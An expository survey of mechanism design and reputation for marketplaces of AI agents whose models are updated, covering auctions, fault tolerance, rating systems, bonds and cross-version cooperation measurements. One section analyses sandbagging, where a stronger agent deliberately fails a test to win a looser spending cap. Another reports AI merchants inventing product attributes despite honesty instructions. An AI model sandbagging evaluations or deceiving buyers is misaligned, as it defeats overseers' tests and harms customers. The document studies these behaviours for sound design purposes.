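Obviousness may be only part of the explanation. In an experiment in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026), subjects submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock determine the outcome. The clock did not change what subjects could do, so the auction was still not obviously strategy-proof, but adding the clock removed about half of the difference in deviations from truthful bidding. A seller might therefore get part of the benefit by changing only how the auction is presented.

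The clock auction makes a mistake less likely but no less harmful. If an update makes the agent with value 90 quit at 70% of its value, which is 63, the agent with value 65 gets the item, as it did with sealed bids.

The class of obviously strategy-proof mechanisms is also small. Li proves that, with three or more agents, no such mechanism can carry out top trading cycles, a standard method for exchanging goods without money. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) reports that none maximises total value in sales of several items, even if each bidder's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the items.

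*Group Obvious Strategy-proofness* (Arribillaga, Massó and Neme, 2025) proves that every outcome rule a designer can implement this way also has an implementation in which truth-telling is obviously dominant for groups, which makes joint deviations less of a problem. But the definition assumes that agents can't pay each other outside the mechanism, and the earlier deal, in which the 65 agent stays out for a share of 25, depends on such a payment.

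### When agents need beliefs about each other

Some useful rules require slightly more of participants. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2019) studies mechanisms in which an agent's best choice can depend on its beliefs about the others' preferences and on its certainty that they are rational, but the agent never has to consider what the others believe. Every strategy-proof mechanism qualifies, as do many others, which can give a designer more flexibility in voting and in trade between two parties.

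A take-it-or-leave-it offer shows how much a seller can lose when the extra assumption fails. A seller with a cost of 20 faces a buyer whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The best price is 60, which sells 40% of the time and earns 16 on average. Suppose an update makes the buyer's agent refuse any deal that leaves the buyer less than 10. The price of 60 now sells only 30% of the time and earns 12 on average, and buyers with values between 60 and 70 miss a purchase that would have benefited both sides. Although the seller's beliefs about values were still right, it was wrong to be certain that the agent would accept every offer profitable to the buyer.

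Level-k models drop that certainty. A level-0 agent follows some habit, and an agent at each higher level plays its best response to the level just below. In the earlier first-price auction with two bidders and values up to 100, if level-0 agents play the equilibrium by bidding half their value, agents at every higher level do the same.

If level 0 instead bids 30% of its value, its bids never exceed 30, so level 1 bids half its value up to a maximum of 30. A bid just above 30 then always beats level 1, and a level-2 agent makes that bid whenever its value exceeds about 37. Two level-2 agents with values of 40 and 90 therefore bid the same amount, and chance decides who gets the item, although neither agent has level 0's habit of bidding 30% of its value. An update can change that habit, the number of steps an agent reasons, or its guess about how many steps the others take.

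In a second-price auction, truthful bidding is a best choice for participants at level 1 and above, whatever level-0 participants do. In *Level-k Mechanism Design* (2019), Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano found that the outcome rules a designer can implement with level-k participants must satisfy conditions very close to the usual ones for equilibrium. Designers can therefore implement little that ordinary incentive constraints rule out.

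### When some agents may do anything

A designer can also avoid predicting what some of the agents will do. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) assumes that at most k of n players are faulty, meaning that they don't act in their own interest. Nobody knows which players are faulty, how many there are or what they will do. Eliaz notes that a faulty player may also be one that is still learning the game or has unknown preferences, so the term fits most agents that an update could produce.

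Suppose a designer recommends an action aᵢ* to each player i. The recommendations form a k-fault-tolerant equilibrium if, for every player i, every alternative action aᵢ and every set M of at most k other players,

uᵢ(aᵢ*, a_R*, a_M) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a_R*, a_M),

whatever actions a_M the players in M take. Here R stands for the remaining players, who follow their recommendations. With k = 0 this is ordinary equilibrium, and with k = n − 1 each recommended action is a best choice whatever everybody else does.

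Eliaz also requires the outcome to remain one the designer wanted after any k players depart from their recommendations, because good incentives for the healthy players don't guarantee this. In a second-price auction, truthful bidding passes the incentive test for every k, but a single faulty bidder that bids above everyone's value takes the item from the bidder who values it most.

He proves that this is possible with at least three players if k < n/2 − 1 and the designer's goal meets two conditions. The first, no veto power, requires the goal to allow any outcome that at least n − 1 players rank first. The second, k-monotonicity, applies when the goal allows outcome c under one set of preferences but not under another. There must then be an alternative b and at least k + 1 players who like c at least as much as b under the first set, one or more of whom prefer b under the second. A dissenting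 group of k + 1 always contains a healthy player, so the mechanism can safely act on its objection.

The proof uses a mechanism in which each player reports everyone's preferences, proposes an outcome and names a number. If at least n − k players agree and their outcome fits the preferences they report, that outcome takes effect. If exactly n − k − 1 agree, the other k + 1 can overturn the result only if they all propose the same alternative and, according to the majority's report, none of them prefers it. In all other cases, the player who named the highest number chooses the outcome.

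All this requires players to know each other's preferences, which is unusual in a market. The designer also has to choose k correctly, because a mechanism built for k faults may not work for k − 1. Tolerating even one fault takes at least five players, so small markets get little protection.

With 20 agents, the bound allows up to 8 faulty agents. If each agent has a 10% chance of becoming faulty, independently of the others, more than 8 will be faulty about 6 times in 100,000. If 12 of the 20 instead run on one model and become faulty together, still with a 10% chance, the expected number of faulty agents remains two, but the number exceeds the bound 10% of the time.

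The updated agents can also control the result, which is worse than the loss of protection alone. With k = 8, agreement among 12 players decides the outcome. If the 12 updated agents make the same false report, the mechanism accepts it as the consensus and overrules the 8 healthy players. Twelve agents with unrelated faults would be unlikely to make the same report. A marketplace could keep each model's share below the bound, for instance at a third, but two models updated at the same time could together still exceed it.

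Eliaz's approach protects the outcome, but not necessarily the payoffs of non-faulty players. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) also requires that up to t faulty players can't harm the rest, and it limits what coalitions can gain.

A designer may also settle for less than the intended outcome. *Safe Implementation*, by Gavan and Penta, requires only that the result be acceptable after up to k deviations. This is achievable in some important economic settings, but the designer may have to give up the punishments that keep participants honest. In their example, when demand is high, a competition authority can deter three firms from colluding only by threatening to let one of them go bankrupt. When demand is low, a bankruptcy is unacceptable even after a deviation. Only the firms know the level of demand, so the authority has to drop the threat and can no longer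 secure the competitive outcome. If the range of possible preferences is rich enough, even plausible safety requirements are impossible to meet, whatever theory of behaviour the designer adopts.

### Agents that do well on average

*Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (Vasilis Syrgkanis and Éva Tardos, 2013) assumes that each agent is a no-regret learner, which in the long run does at least as well on average as its best fixed action would have done. Agents don't have to reach an equilibrium or reason about their rivals. The paper bounds the price of anarchy, which compares the total value in the worst outcome of such play with the maximum possible.

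In a first-price auction, let v be the highest value any agent has for the item, and p the highest bid by that agent's rivals. If the agent had always bid v/2, it would have gained v/2 whenever p was lower and at worst nothing otherwise, so at least v/2 − p in every round. Because it has no regret, it gained at least that much on average. The other agents gained at least zero on average, since they could have bid zero. The seller received at least p. Together, the participants and the seller therefore gained at least v/2 on average, half of the maximum.

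A random comparison bid gives a better bound. Suppose the agent had drawn its bid b from the range 0 to (1 − 1/e)v with density 1/(v − b). Its expected gain would have been at least

∫ (v − b) × 1/(v − b) db = (1 − 1/e)v − p,

integrating from p to (1 − 1/e)v. The same addition now guarantees 1 − 1/e, about 63% of the maximum. Syrgkanis and Tardos call a mechanism (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any bids, such individual switches would together earn participants at least λ times the maximum value minus μ times the revenue. The guarantee is then λ/max(1, μ). It carries over to many auctions held at once, provided the items don't complement each other.

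Michal Feldman, Brendan Lucier and Noam Nisan showed in 2016 that if values are fixed and agents never bid above them, the guarantee for no-regret learners rises to 81%, although revenue can fall to 26% of the second-highest value. Yaonan Jin and Pinyan Lu proved in 2022 that the exact worst case for agents in equilibrium with independent private values is 1 − 1/e², about 86%. A model update can easily take agents out of equilibrium, so the figures for learners are more relevant here.

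The second-price auction does worse by this standard. Suppose the agent that values the item at 40 always bids 100 and the other two bid zero. It gets the item for free, and the agent that values it at 90 could win only by paying 100, so nobody has regret, but efficiency is 44%. Guaranteeing any efficiency above zero requires the further assumption that agents don't overbid. Strategy-proofness helps an agent that looks for its best bid, but does little for one that has settled into a bidding habit that doesn't lower its payoff.

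A freshly updated agent may not meet the no-regret condition. A language model's weights usually stay fixed between updates, so it learns from past auctions only if the surrounding software stores the results and includes them in its input. Without this, it may still have low regret if its usual bids happen to suit the market. But suppose an agent with a value of 90 starts bidding 30% of its value against a rival that bids half. It bids 27, wins 54% of the time and gains 34 on average, when a bid of 45 would have gained 40.5. If it never adjusts, it gains about 6.5 less per auction than it could have, and the welfare bound weakens by the same amount.

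Even an agent built to learn needs many auctions to reach low regret. Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm, chooses among 100 possible bids with an average regret of at most √(ln 100/(2T)) after T auctions, as a share of the largest possible gain. This bound is 16% after 90 auctions and 5% after about 900. Since the regrets of all agents count against the 63%, a market with one auction a day and an update every quarter may never have a useful guarantee. A long record from before the update doesn't help, because 10,000 good auctions followed by 500 bad ones still average out to little regret. Anyone checking the condition therefore has to start counting again at the update.

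Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2016), in *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population*, study games in which new participants replace old ones in every round. They show that total value can stay high even with frequent turnover, provided that agents have low regret over recent stretches as well as overall. Their model assumes that participants are replaced independently of each other, whereas a shared model update in effect replaces many in the same round.

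A similar condition applies when a designer steers agents with payments. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, proposes a scheme that first learns how an agent responds and then pays it to act in ways that increase total value. If the agent's regret is low, total value approaches the maximum. Helou also cites results showing that without some structure in how agents respond, the designer's average loss doesn't shrink, no matter how long the designer spends learning.

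Low regret doesn't protect the agent's owner from a seller that knows how the agent learns. Suppose a buyer's value for an item is 25 half the time, and 50 or 100 a quarter of the time each. A seller that charges a fixed price earns at most 25 per round on average. The buyer's agent buys if buying at its current value has paid off on average so far. Now suppose the seller gives the item away in the first half of the rounds and charges 100 in the second half. When the value is 100 or 50, the agent buys until the end. When the value is 25, it stops a third of the way through the second half, because its losses have cancelled its earlier gains. The seller earns about 33 per round on average.

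*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg, 2018) proves that a more elaborate scheme can take nearly all of such a buyer's value, which is 50 per round here. It also constructs a no-regret algorithm against which the seller can do no better than the best fixed price. So whether the buyer can be exploited depends on which algorithm it uses, and an update might change that without affecting its regret. Timing also matters, because if an update wipes the agent's memory halfway through, the seller has given the item away and gained nothing from it.

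### An agent whose aims and abilities are unknown

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) returns to agents that optimise, but assumes the designer knows much less about them. An agent's type consists of its preferences, its available actions and its information about the world. The agent makes a report, receives a recommendation, observes a private signal and then acts. The report can be a statement, a test score or a track record.

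An agent can hide a capability by failing a test on purpose, but it can't pass a test that requires a capability it lacks. Under this restriction, Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle. Any outcome that some mechanism can achieve in equilibrium can also be achieved by one in which the agent reports its type honestly and follows a recommendation it is able to carry out. The designer must also deter double deviations, in which an agent misreports its type and then disobeys the recommendation.

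In their example of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), the right action is a number θ, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, such as an amount to spend. The agent observes θ but prefers θ + b, where b is its bias. Its capability c is the highest action it can take. The designer can't observe θ, so it sets a cap on the agent's action.

If the designer knew the agent's type, the best cap would be the lower of 1 − b and c. A cap of a binds when θ is above a − b, and it should equal the average θ in those cases. Solving a = (a − b + 1)/2 gives a = 1 − b.

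Suppose first that bias falls with capability, as b = 0.5 − 0.4c. An agent with c = 0.75 gets a cap of 0.75, and one with c = 1 gets 0.9. The stronger agent has no reason to hide its strength, and the weaker one can't fake more strength than it has, so testing works as well as knowing the agent's type.

Now suppose that bias rises with capability, as b = 0.4c − 0.1. The ideal caps are 0.75 for the weaker agent and 0.7 for the stronger one. The stronger agent would therefore underperform on the test to get the looser cap. Since caps can't fall as scores rise, the best the designer can do is set one cap for everyone, which is about 0.75 if c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The designer then does no better with the test than without it. A marketplace that grants larger spending limits to agents with better scores therefore relies on stronger models being better aligned with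 their owners.

The model keeps the agent's type fixed from the report to the action. Applying it to updates means treating each update as a new draw of the type, and the old report then gives the designer little information about the new agent unless the designer knows how the draws are related. The rule against counterfeiting can also fail if a deployer tests one version and then runs a weaker one, because the weaker agent then holds a certificate it could not have earned.

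When there are several agents, Bergemann and colleagues propose scoring each one on what it reports about the others. This can implement any outcome if agents of different types have distinct beliefs about each other. They offer it as a benchmark in the spirit of Crémer and McLean. Like the side bets in the earlier auction, it is likely to be fragile because an update can change those beliefs. They require only that good behaviour be one of the equilibria, and they leave preventing collusion to future work.

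### Deployers choose the players

Treating an update as a random draw ignores that the deployer may have picked the new model because of what rivals were using. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat this choice as a separate game played before the agents meet. In their stylised example, two parties to a contract negotiation each choose a strong or a cheap model, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. Each cell gives the first party's payoff, then the second's.

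| Second party's choice | First party picks the strong model | First party picks the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model, no tool | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| Cheap model, no tool | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| Strong model with tool | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| Cheap model with tool | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

The first party does better with the cheap model whatever the second chooses, and the second does better with the cheap model and the tool. Each earns 3.90, although both would earn more with strong models and no tool. Neither has made a mistake, and their agents may negotiate well. If the platform bans the tool, both parties still choose cheap models, and their total earnings rise from 7.80 to 8.47. But the second party's earnings fall from 3.90 to 3.85, so it has a reason to oppose the ban.

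Madmon and Tennenholtz also apply the idea to measured bargaining results for 13 models. With no restriction, the only equilibrium pairs Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both sides to Gemini models raises their combined payoff by about 11%, but only if the platform also excludes Gemini 1.5 Flash. Otherwise there is a second equilibrium in which both sides choose that model and do worse than with no restriction. Recommending particular pairs of models, and giving the deployers vouchers if both comply, raises the combined payoff by about 30%, at an expected cost of about 10% of the original payoff.

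These remedies depend on a table of payoffs for specific model versions. A new model release adds a row and a column, and an update under an existing name changes entries that deployers and the platform may still rely on.

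## Theory: reputation when the agent behind a name is replaced

A platform that can't keep a payoff table current for every model can let its users judge agents by their records instead. A reputation system collects reports of how each participant has behaved and shows them to future trading partners. Buyers use the record to infer traits they can't observe directly, such as reliability. The record also deters cheating, because agents that cheat lose later trade.

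A model swap under an unchanged name weakens both effects. The record describes a model that is no longer in use, and the old model is unaffected if its successor ruins the name's reputation. Reputation can then deter only the agent's deployer, or operator, which chooses the model and how much to test it but doesn't control how carefully the model handles each order.

### What twenty successes are worth after an update

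A good agent delivers what it promised 95% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time. A buyer initially thinks the two are equally likely. Each success multiplies the odds of "good" by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. Each failure divides them by 8, because a bad agent fails 40% of the time and a good one 5%. After twenty successes in a row, the odds that the agent is good are about 9,800 to 1, a probability of 0.9999.

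The operator then announces an update. The buyer thinks there is a 70% chance that it leaves the agent's reliability unchanged and a 30% chance that it redraws the type, as if a new agent had arrived. The buyer's probability that the agent is good falls to 0.7 × 0.9999 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.85. It rises to 0.989 after six more successes and passes 0.99 after the seventh.

A buyer who doesn't know about the update will react too little to failures. One failure lowers the informed buyer's estimate of the probability that the agent is good from 0.85 to 0.41, but lowers the uninformed buyer's only from 0.9999 to 0.9992. If the update did produce a bad agent, the informed buyer's estimate typically takes about 3 deliveries to fall to even odds, and the uninformed buyer's takes about 17.

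A plain average of past ratings does worse than either buyer. It stays at 100% on the day of the update, and if the new version is bad, it takes about 26 deliveries to fall to 77.5%, halfway between 95% and 60%. If the earlier record were 200 deliveries at 95%, it would take another 200 deliveries to fall that far. A long record reassures buyers, but it makes the average slower to reflect a change.

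### Why occasional replacement can keep effort worthwhile

An update destroys information, but a reputation may not last even without one. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) study a long-lived player who faces a series of customers, each of whom trades once. The player is either a committed type, who always behaves well, or a normal type, who would rather cut corners. Customers see only noisy signs of how it behaves. If good behaviour isn't an equilibrium of the one-off game, customers almost surely learn in the end that a normal player isn't committed.

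The reason is that a player with a near-perfect reputation loses little from a lapse. If buyers in the example pay a price equal to the chance of delivery, one failure at a belief of 0.9999 lowers the next price by 0.00025. Straight after the update, when the belief is 0.85, one failure lowers the next price by 0.15, about 600 times as much. A normal player with a near-perfect record therefore lapses occasionally, and buyers eventually learn its type from the lapses. Cripps and his co-authors conclude that lasting reputations need some process by which uncertainty about types is "continually replenished".

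In Bengt Holmström's 1982 model, managers work hard to influence the market's estimate of their talent, and this motive fades as the market learns, unless talent keeps changing. George Mailath and Larry Samuelson applied the idea to firms in 2001. In their model, a firm is either competent and able to choose high effort, or inept and stuck with low effort, and in each period a new firm may take over the name without customers noticing. If high effort costs the firm little enough, there is an equilibrium in which competent firms always work hard, because customers never become so sure of a firm that they ignore bad news. Without replacement, that equilibrium disappears. The result assumes that customers react only to their current belief about the firm, which rules out organised boycotts.

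The table applies their model to the delivery example. Competent agents deliver 95% of the time and inept ones 60%, and half of all replacements are competent.

| Chance of an unseen replacement, per delivery | Highest belief that the agent is competent | Price at that belief | Price lost through one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 1 | 0.950 | approaches 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.950 | 0.003 |
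| 2% | 0.973 | 0.941 | 0.056 |
| 20% | 0.778 | 0.872 | 0.152 |
| 50% | 0.603 | 0.811 | 0.096 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.775 | 0 |

More frequent replacement always lowers the price a good agent can earn, but up to a point it raises the cost of a failure. That increase is tiny for a busy agent. One that makes a thousand deliveries between replacements is in the 0.1% row, where a failure costs almost nothing. The increase is much larger for an agent that handles a few large orders between updates.

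The theory needs two adjustments to apply to model updates. First, it assumes that the old owner leaves and so ignores what happens to the name afterwards. An operator that updates its model stays and keeps the revenue, so it has more reason to protect the name. Second, the theory assumes that customers know how often replacements happen but never see one. If operators announce updates, customers' confidence in the agent falls at each update and then climbs back towards certainty, so the incentive to protect the name is strong just after an update and fades until the next.

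Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations*, show that rare, unseen replacement can protect a patient player's payoff after any history, however bad. The guarantee approaches what the player could earn by binding itself publicly to its best course of action. The shortfall depends on the sum

(1 − δ) ln(1/((1 − λ)μ)) + ln(1/λ),

where δ is the discount factor, λ is the chance that the player survives to the next period and μ is the share of committed types among newcomers. The first term reflects the cost of rebuilding trust from the worst possible record, and the second the damage from replacement itself. With δ = 0.999 and μ = 0.1, the sum is 0.01 if replacement comes once in a thousand periods and 0.11 if it comes once in ten. So the result favours markets where many trades take place between updates.

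Replacement can also make punishment less credible. In Christopher Phelan's 2006 model, customers can't shun a cheat forever, because a return to good conduct might mean that somebody new has taken over. Opportunists therefore build trust, abuse it and then rebuild it. An AI operator has an even better excuse, since it can truthfully say that it has changed the model.

Customers may also replace an agent themselves by dropping it and trying another. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) analyses this for voters and politicians, some of whom always work hard while others may shirk. When incentives are too weak to make the shirkers work in every period, voters eventually remove every one of them and permanently keep a politician who always works hard. When incentives are strong enough, there are good equilibria, but also bad ones in which shirking recurs forever. The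 first result requires types to be permanent. If an update redraws a good agent's type, the buyer has to start searching again.

### Names that operators can sell or abandon

Replacing a model without telling users resembles selling a business without telling its customers, who see the same name but deal with a new owner. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models a firm whose only asset is its name. If customers can't observe changes of ownership, there is always an active market for names, and no equilibrium exists in which only good firms buy good names. Intuitively, customers pay for the name before they have seen the new owner's work, so a bad firm initially profits from it just as a good one does.

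The right to sell a name gives its owner a reason to build up its reputation, but Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation*, find that allowing such sales also delays the reward. Successful firms collect the full value of their reputation when they sell the name, and earn smaller premiums for good work while they are still active. If firms discount the future, all of them are worse off than if trademark sales were banned.

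AI agents already have tradeable names. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries in which agents on a blockchain record their identities and ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 170,000 agents registered on three blockchains between the January 2026 launch and mid-May. Each agent's identity is a token to which clients attach their ratings. The token's owner can sell it or change the file that describes the agent.

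For now, though, updates are a minor threat to these records, because few of them are reliable anyway. Xiong and his co-authors put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at between a quarter of a cent and 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as probable members of coordinated groups. Without those reviewers' feedback, between 16% and 87% of rated agents had no valid ratings left. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that a single top rating can lift the median rated agent above a typical trust threshold of 90 out of 100. An average rating can therefore change far too easily when an agent has few ratings and far too slowly when it has many.

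An operator with a bad record can also abandon the name and register again. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The social cost of cheap pseudonyms*, show that a market can survive this if newcomers accept poor treatment until they have built a record. In a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement sustains significantly more cooperation. An entry fee would let buyers trust newcomers at once, but it would keep out participants who expect to earn little. Friedman and Resnick also describe free identities that nobody can replace, which standard encryption can provide. An operator could still change the model behind such an identity.

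In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), a small share of firms can erase parts of their record. Customers then distrust short records because the rest may have been deleted. If firms are long-lived, even honest ones build reputations so slowly that their expected payoff is close to the worst the market can impose on them, however patient they are. A marketplace that lets operators clear their ratings after an update could make customers distrust every new agent for the same reason.

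Vial and Zurita (2013), in *Incentives and Reputation when Names can be Replaced*, find that the option to escape punishment by changing names generally weakens firms' incentives to be careful, but that its overall effect on how careful they are is ambiguous.

### What a score should follow, and for how long

A platform can attach scores to the operator, to the model version or to both. An operator's score still deters bad behaviour after an update, because the operator remains and can lose future trade. But the score may be a poor predictor of how the new model behaves, and an operator can earn a good score with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one.

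A score for the model version lets buyers pool evidence. If fifty operators run the same new version, buyers soon learn how good it is from the operators' combined deliveries. But when one operator configures its agent carelessly, all fifty share the damage to the score, so each has little reason to take care. An operator may also claim to run a well-rated version while using a cheaper one.

Keeping both scores lets a platform learn how risky each operator's updates are. If an operator's past updates suggest a 10% chance of a redraw instead of 30%, buyers' belief falls only to 0.95 after the next update, and four successes are enough to raise it above 0.99 again. An operator could exploit this by making a series of harmless updates before a harmful one.

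Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, note that classical reputation systems assume stable identities and don't directly address code replacement. They propose a verifiable link between the responsible user, the agent's code and an accountable identity. Such a link should expose a change in the agent's own code, but it might not expose a change that a model provider makes to a service the code calls. They also propose separate reputations for separate topics, which they test in simulations against colluding agents that behave differently across topics. *AgentReputation* (2026) similarly proposes a separate reputation card for each context.

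Resetting the score at every update is simpler. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes that an agent advertise a measured success rate with the evidence, the model version and an expiry date. A change of version would void the evidence and force a new test. The proposal is conceptual, with no measurements. In the delivery example, an agent needs ten successes to pass 0.99 after a full reset, compared with seven if buyers keep the old record and discount it. After a minor update with only a 5% chance of a redraw, it still needs ten with a reset but only three with discounting.

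A reset costs a good agent little if buyers respond by paying less. If its next deliveries all succeed, the agent loses a total of about 0.62 in revenue, which is less than the price of one delivery. The reset costs far more if buyers ignore every agent below 0.99, because the agent then gets no orders to rebuild its record with.

Operators can time their updates to exploit resets. They may postpone useful updates or combine several into one. An operator with a bad score may instead release a trivial update to clear it. Scheduled resets also weaken deterrence as the reset date approaches. If a good name earns an operator 1 per week and the operator discounts by 5% a week, losing the name forever costs 19. With a reset every 13 weeks, losing it costs 8.7 in the first week of the cycle and nothing in the last. A platform could carry bad scores across updates and reset only good ones, but an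 operator with a bad score would then have less reason to fix its agent.

Discounting old ratings lets a score adjust to an update without anyone knowing when it happened. If each rating counts 90% as much as the one after it, the score moves halfway to the new version's true delivery rate in 7 deliveries. At 99%, this takes 69 deliveries. But the faster score is noisier, typically straying about 5 percentage points from a good agent's true rate, compared with 1.5 for the slower one.

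Discounting also makes past cheating count for less. With the 90% weight, a failure counts for less than a tenth as much as a new one after 22 deliveries. Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz showed that when customers can see only a limited number of recent actions, an opportunist behaves well until its visible record is clean, exploits it once and starts again. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) finds a partial remedy when customers don't know the exact order of past actions. They then have to punish the opportunist after a wider range of histories, and harsher punishment can deter it from exploiting its reputation. But customers who don't know the order can't tell which ratings came before an update and which came after.

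All of these rules give operators some reason to hide updates. In the delivery example, announcing an update lowers the belief from 0.9999 to 0.85, while a silent update doesn't lower it if nobody finds out. If buyers expect silent updates, they will discount every agent's record a little, as in the table, even the records of operators that changed nothing. Technical checks of which model is running and legal duties to disclose changes could both make silence less attractive.

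### Bonds

A bond that an operator forfeits after misconduct works even if the operator's reputation is worth little. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation attracts business that it can either serve honestly or steal from. A better reputation brings more future income, but it also gives the agent more money to steal. If the agent keeps its name after a theft, it keeps the depth of its record. When each new outcome counts for 5% of the score, one theft lowers a score of 0.95 only to about 0.90. If the agent starts again under a new name, it loses both the score and the depth.

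They derive the bond, as a share of the business handled, below which a single theft can pay more than one period of honest work:

b = (θ − f − R/V)/(1 − a).

Here θ is the share of the money the agent could take, f is its fee, R is the cost of starting again, V is the largest volume of business it can attract and a is the cost of tying up each unit of the bond. With θ = 0.5, f = 0.05, R = 0 and a = 0.02, the required bond is 46% of the business handled. Posting it costs an honest agent 0.9% of that business, or 18% of its fee. The formula leaves out the value of future trade, so an agent with a valuable reputation may need a smaller bond. But an update can make the bond too small. If a more capable model could take 80% of the money instead of half, the required bond would rise to 77%.

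A bond can also discourage an operator from choosing an unreliable model. If the bad agent in the delivery example costs 0.07 less per delivery to run, a forfeit of 0.2 per failure cancels the saving, because the bad agent fails 35 percentage points more often. The good agent still fails 5% of the time and loses 0.01 per delivery on average. An operator that can't tell whether an update has made its agent worse faces a larger expected loss, so it has a reason to test the new version before deploying it.

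### Whether AI agents care about their ratings

Bonds and ratings deter only if somebody responds to them. When the model makes the day-to-day decisions, its response matters as well as its operator's. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how well language models respond. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), agents learned about each other through direct encounters and gossip and could change whom they dealt with. The system prevented the collapse of cooperation that earlier studies had found among such agents.

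*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates markets for services such as repairs, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Reputation had mixed effects on sellers' honesty and no consistent effect on total welfare, and its benefits were less stable than in experiments with people. Part of the problem was that buyers bought whenever prices were low enough, without considering whether the seller stood to gain from cheating them.

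Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested AI merchants that write their own product listings. Under competitive pressure, merchants with an instruction to be honest still invented product attributes in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model. The platform in the experiment can't check these claims, so it uses complaints. If D is the complaint rate and r is the merchant's reputation between 0 and 1, the merchant's reputation falls by

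c(1 + 3.6r) × max(0, D − 0.075),

where c sets the overall severity. The threshold of 7.5% forgives mistaken complaints about honest merchants. The factor 1 + 3.6r makes the penalty 4.6 times as heavy for a merchant with a perfect reputation as for one with none, because buyers scrutinise a trusted merchant's claims less and so complain less often. This should also help when an update makes a highly rated merchant dishonest, since its score would fall quickly where a plain average would barely move.

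The threshold has to match buyers' behaviour, and some buyers may be AI agents too. If an update made these agents complain more readily, honest merchants' complaint rates could exceed the 7.5% threshold. Yang and her co-authors set the threshold from the complaint rates of the merchants with the fewest complaints, so a platform could re-estimate it after such a change if enough merchants are honest.

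The penalty changed the merchants' behaviour only when their software added a short note after a round in which a merchant's score fell. The note reminded the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider what might have reduced them. With this note, all four models invented far fewer attributes when lying reduced their sales. A placebo note with the same timing didn't account for the effect, and stating the reputation rule in the prompt didn't lead the models to correct themselves in the same way. An operator that dropped the note in a routine software update could therefore undo the deterrent without any change to the model or the platform's rules.

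## Measurements: how behaviour differs between model versions, prompts and fine-tunes

The note that kept those merchants honest worked on four models, but it might not work on the next version of any of them. To find out how much an update can change behaviour, researchers need to test successive versions of a model in the same games. Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026) makes such a comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including auctions, bargaining, coordination and trust. The models played 51,906 trials, most ten rounds long. Each prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and the full history of both players' moves.

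### Similar skill, different willingness to cooperate

The models behaved similarly in competitive and coordination games. For example, players in coordination games matched each other's choices between 62% and 85% of the time, depending on the model, with a standard deviation across models of 6% of the mean. Cooperation rates varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 52% of the mean. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time.

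The cooperation rate pools ten games, four of which are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play such a game once. The table lists some of Affonso's rates by product line, with the number of cooperation trials in brackets.

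| Product line | Earlier version | Next version | Latest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3% (439) | GPT-4.1: 38.5% (432) | GPT-5: 6.3% (414) |
| OpenAI, Nano | – | GPT-4.1: 15.1% (466) | GPT-5: 1.5% (378) |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1: 53.7% (68) | GPT-5.3: 23.0% (90) | GPT-5.4: 48.4% (80) |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3% (616) | Gemini 2.5: 28.5% (587) | Gemini 3: 56.8% (549) |
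| Google, Pro | – | Gemini 3: 56.2% (61) | Gemini 3.1: 35.7% (56) |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | – | Claude 4.5: 69.0% (87) | Claude 4.6: 70.9% (90) |

Affonso describes a 33-fold fall in cooperation at OpenAI and a nearly sevenfold rise at Google. The 33-fold figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller size class. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation falls eightfold. Affonso also writes that a firm making this upgrade would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but the defection rate less than doubles, from about 50% to 94%.

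Size therefore explains only part of the OpenAI trend, since cooperation fell within both the Mini and the Nano line. The trend doesn't extend to the full-size models, where cooperation dropped and then mostly recovered. Google's rise in cooperation was not consistent either, since Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro.

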